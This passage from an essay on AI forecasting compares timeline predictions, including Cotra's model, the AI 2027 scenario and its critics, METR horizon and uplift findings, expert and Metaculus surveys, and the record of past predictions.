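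A discussion on Astral Codex Ten offers two explanations. According to the post, only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra did her work; she rounded its figure down, but rounding up would still have given a date far too late. A commenter suspects that social pressure had decided her answer in advance, and that if the rate of algorithmic progress had been higher, she would have adjusted another input to keep the result respectable. His evidence is that she later moved her forecast earlier by making about five changes to her model, none of which simply raised that rate. He also notes that her forecast moved in the same direction as opinion around her.

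The commenter admits that his theory is hard to refute. Her revision also came before ChatGPT, when there was less pressure to predict an early date. The simpler explanation, that the one available study gave a bad number, seems enough.

Cotra was predicting an AI that transforms the economy. None has appeared, but it's too early to say that the forecast failed. One of its inputs has proved wrong, in a way that suggests a date earlier than 2050.

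### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario, in places month by month, in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of its five authors, defends the detail in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a specific one makes people work out how events would fit together.

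Many readers took the title as the authors' prediction. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been the single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives an 18% chance that an event will happen in 2027, 14% for 2028, 10% for 2029, 8% for 2030 and less for each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, and there is an 82% chance that the event will not happen in 2027.

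The model behind the scenario drew heavier criticism. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main complaint concerned a version of the forecast in which time horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then infinitely many doublings fit into

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

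The horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting length. An AI that needs ten doublings to reach the required horizon takes 29 months. One whose horizon starts a million times shorter needs thirty doublings, but takes only 43 months. If every doubling took the same time, the two would take 45 and 135 months. The assumed shape of the curve therefore largely determines the forecast date, and what AI can do today hardly affects it.

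The authors accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but they kept the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth. They argue that skilled people can work on a project of any length, so an AI that matched them at everything would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. This is a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential if AI is ever to match people at everything. It doesn't show that this has begun, or that each doubling will take 10% less time than the one before.

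Early results fell short of the faster curve. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's results for GPT-5, which put the model's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the curve in *AI 2027* required four hours by the end of the year and that he couldn't see any model getting there. None did, though Mythos Preview reached about three hours the following spring. The doubling time also stayed at around three and a half months between January and November 2026. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, three doublings should have cut it by about a quarter. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks in between.

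By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead no longer wanted to depend on horizons. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it wasn't clear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland added that his earlier personal guess of 2030 for a superhuman coder now looked better than the old model's forecast of December 2028.

Their preferred method now starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a starting uplift of 2, a doubling every 5 months, and an automated coder once uplift reaches 20. On those estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

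The end point is clearer than before, but the starting point is now uncertain. A METR study had found uplifts as low as 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from that value, the wait is 44 months. Anthropic's staff estimate their own uplift at 4. Starting there, with a doubling time of 3.5 months also derived from Anthropic's surveys, the wait is 9 months.

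### The revisions of November 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates because METR found that AI was improving about twice as fast as before at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after that finding, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August they had judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed of *AI 2027*. They now estimate that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of that scenario.

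They forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely on AIs alone for its research than on the best human researchers working without AI. All of them now expect this in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's forecast |
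|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2027 the most likely year, median somewhat later |
| Around New Year 2026 | Automated coder: median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 |

His dates moved later and then earlier again, as they sometimes should when a forecaster updates honestly. But the latest move rests mainly on one report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed could be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

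The new dates also come from models that the report had just cast doubt on. Even the most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. One of the new methods keeps the August model and discards every simulated future without such a speed-up. The remaining futures give a median of February 2027. A model that gave a very low probability to something that then happened may well be wrong about what comes next. Simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in research judgment or in reported productivity, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

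Forecasts that rely on self-reported productivity can vary widely. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said on average that they were 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. With 12 in place of Kokotajlo's 2, the uplift model predicts the automated coder in four months.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these updates but not their size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

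Alarm about AI has spread further than the evidence for it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months, while most people in his field still expect such dangers to be a few years away. The field is small, and its members are closely connected. Christiano, for example, is married to Cotra, who works at METR. If ten forecasters read the same report and each move their dates by a year, their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

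### Asking people

Surveys reach beyond this circle, but their answers depend heavily on the question. The clearest example is a survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts in the autumn of 2023 (Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

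| Question | 50% date in the 2022 survey | 50% date in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

The two dates from 2023 are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation. Perhaps the dates differ because "task" brings to mind a test question and "occupation" a nurse on a ward with patients, colleagues and a supervisor. If so, the researchers who answered about occupations were thinking of all the parts of a job that tests leave out. Within a year, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, so neither was a very settled opinion.

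In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI under a strict definition: AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote the 2050 date without this condition. Half of 80% is 40%, so these experts give AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and their unconditional median is later.

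Forecasters on Metaculus give much earlier dates, but for much less demanding definitions. In July 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a test of interpreting pronouns and on the mathematics section of a college entrance exam, and learn an old video game. They expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032, which requires a harder Turing test, strong results in examinations and programming, and a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. In 2020, their date for this second system was decades later.

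In 2026, a newspaper could accurately report that forecasters expect general AI in 2028, in 2032 or around 2050. The dates may differ partly because Metaculus attracts people who like forecasting and follow AI closely. They may also differ because forecasts define general AI differently, since a system might pass Metaculus's video game and car assembly tests without being able to do an accountant's job.

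### What became of earlier predictions

Forecasts of a transformation have a poor record. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. Musk said in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025. Vinge was more careful, writing in his 1993 essay that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast could still come true in the next few years.

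Forecasts of test scores have more often underestimated progress. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best AI would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, in June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, as the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). Around the same time, Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems first reached the gold-medal standard that year.

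Sceptics have also made wrong predictions. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2011 that human-level AI would not come by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes his argument that human-level AI would require a deep understanding of the brain, a way to copy brains, or an equivalent built from scratch, and that AI research was not improving fast enough for the last of these. AI Impacts objected that he gave too little evidence to judge the pace of research. His date hasn't been tested yet, but he was wrong that AI research was unlikely to speed up.

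On 14 January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in March she called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. In November, METR found a horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra. At that point the January guess looked too low and the March one too high, but Anthropic had stronger models internally and the year was not over.

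*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on at least one early benchmark. Another commenter under tdo's post noted that it forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a programming test, by the end of August 2025, when the best result was about 75%. AI Futures Project considers its forecast of public attention to AI the biggest miss among those it measured. It also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign of that.

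### Too slow about tests, too fast about the world

Part of the explanation is that developers try to improve scores on tests, especially tests that a program can mark. A forecaster who extends the old rate of improvement leaves out the extra effort that a test attracts. Cotra also started from the long-run average, and added only a little for the chance that progress had recently sped up.

No company can train an AI system directly to transform an economy. Such a transformation requires many abilities that nobody has a test for, and then new equipment, rules and habits. People who predict that it will come early tend to pick one impressive ability and assume that a system with that ability will have the rest. Simon's programs could prove theorems in logic, which looked like one of the highest achievements of the human mind. A machine that could tidy a room as a child can seemed easy by comparison,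 but proved much harder to build.

The pattern has exceptions that fit this account. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is an economic outcome. But revenue can rise as soon as customers pay for a useful tool, before they reorganise anything.

There is also a statistical reason to distrust the contrast. No transformation has happened, so every forecast of one whose date has passed was too early, and no forecast can yet be shown to be too late. If a transformation came in 2029, the AI Impacts survey's date, the experts' 2050 and Cotra's original median would all turn out to be too late. Forecasts of test scores don't have this problem, because new results come in every few months and can turn out higher or lower than predicted.

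The failed predictions of Simon, Good and Musk are therefore weaker evidence about today's forecasts than they seem. They are a good reason to distrust anyone who infers a date from one impressive machine. But they don't show whether 2032 or 2050 is too early, because a list of only past dates would look the same whether the transformation was three years away or 300.
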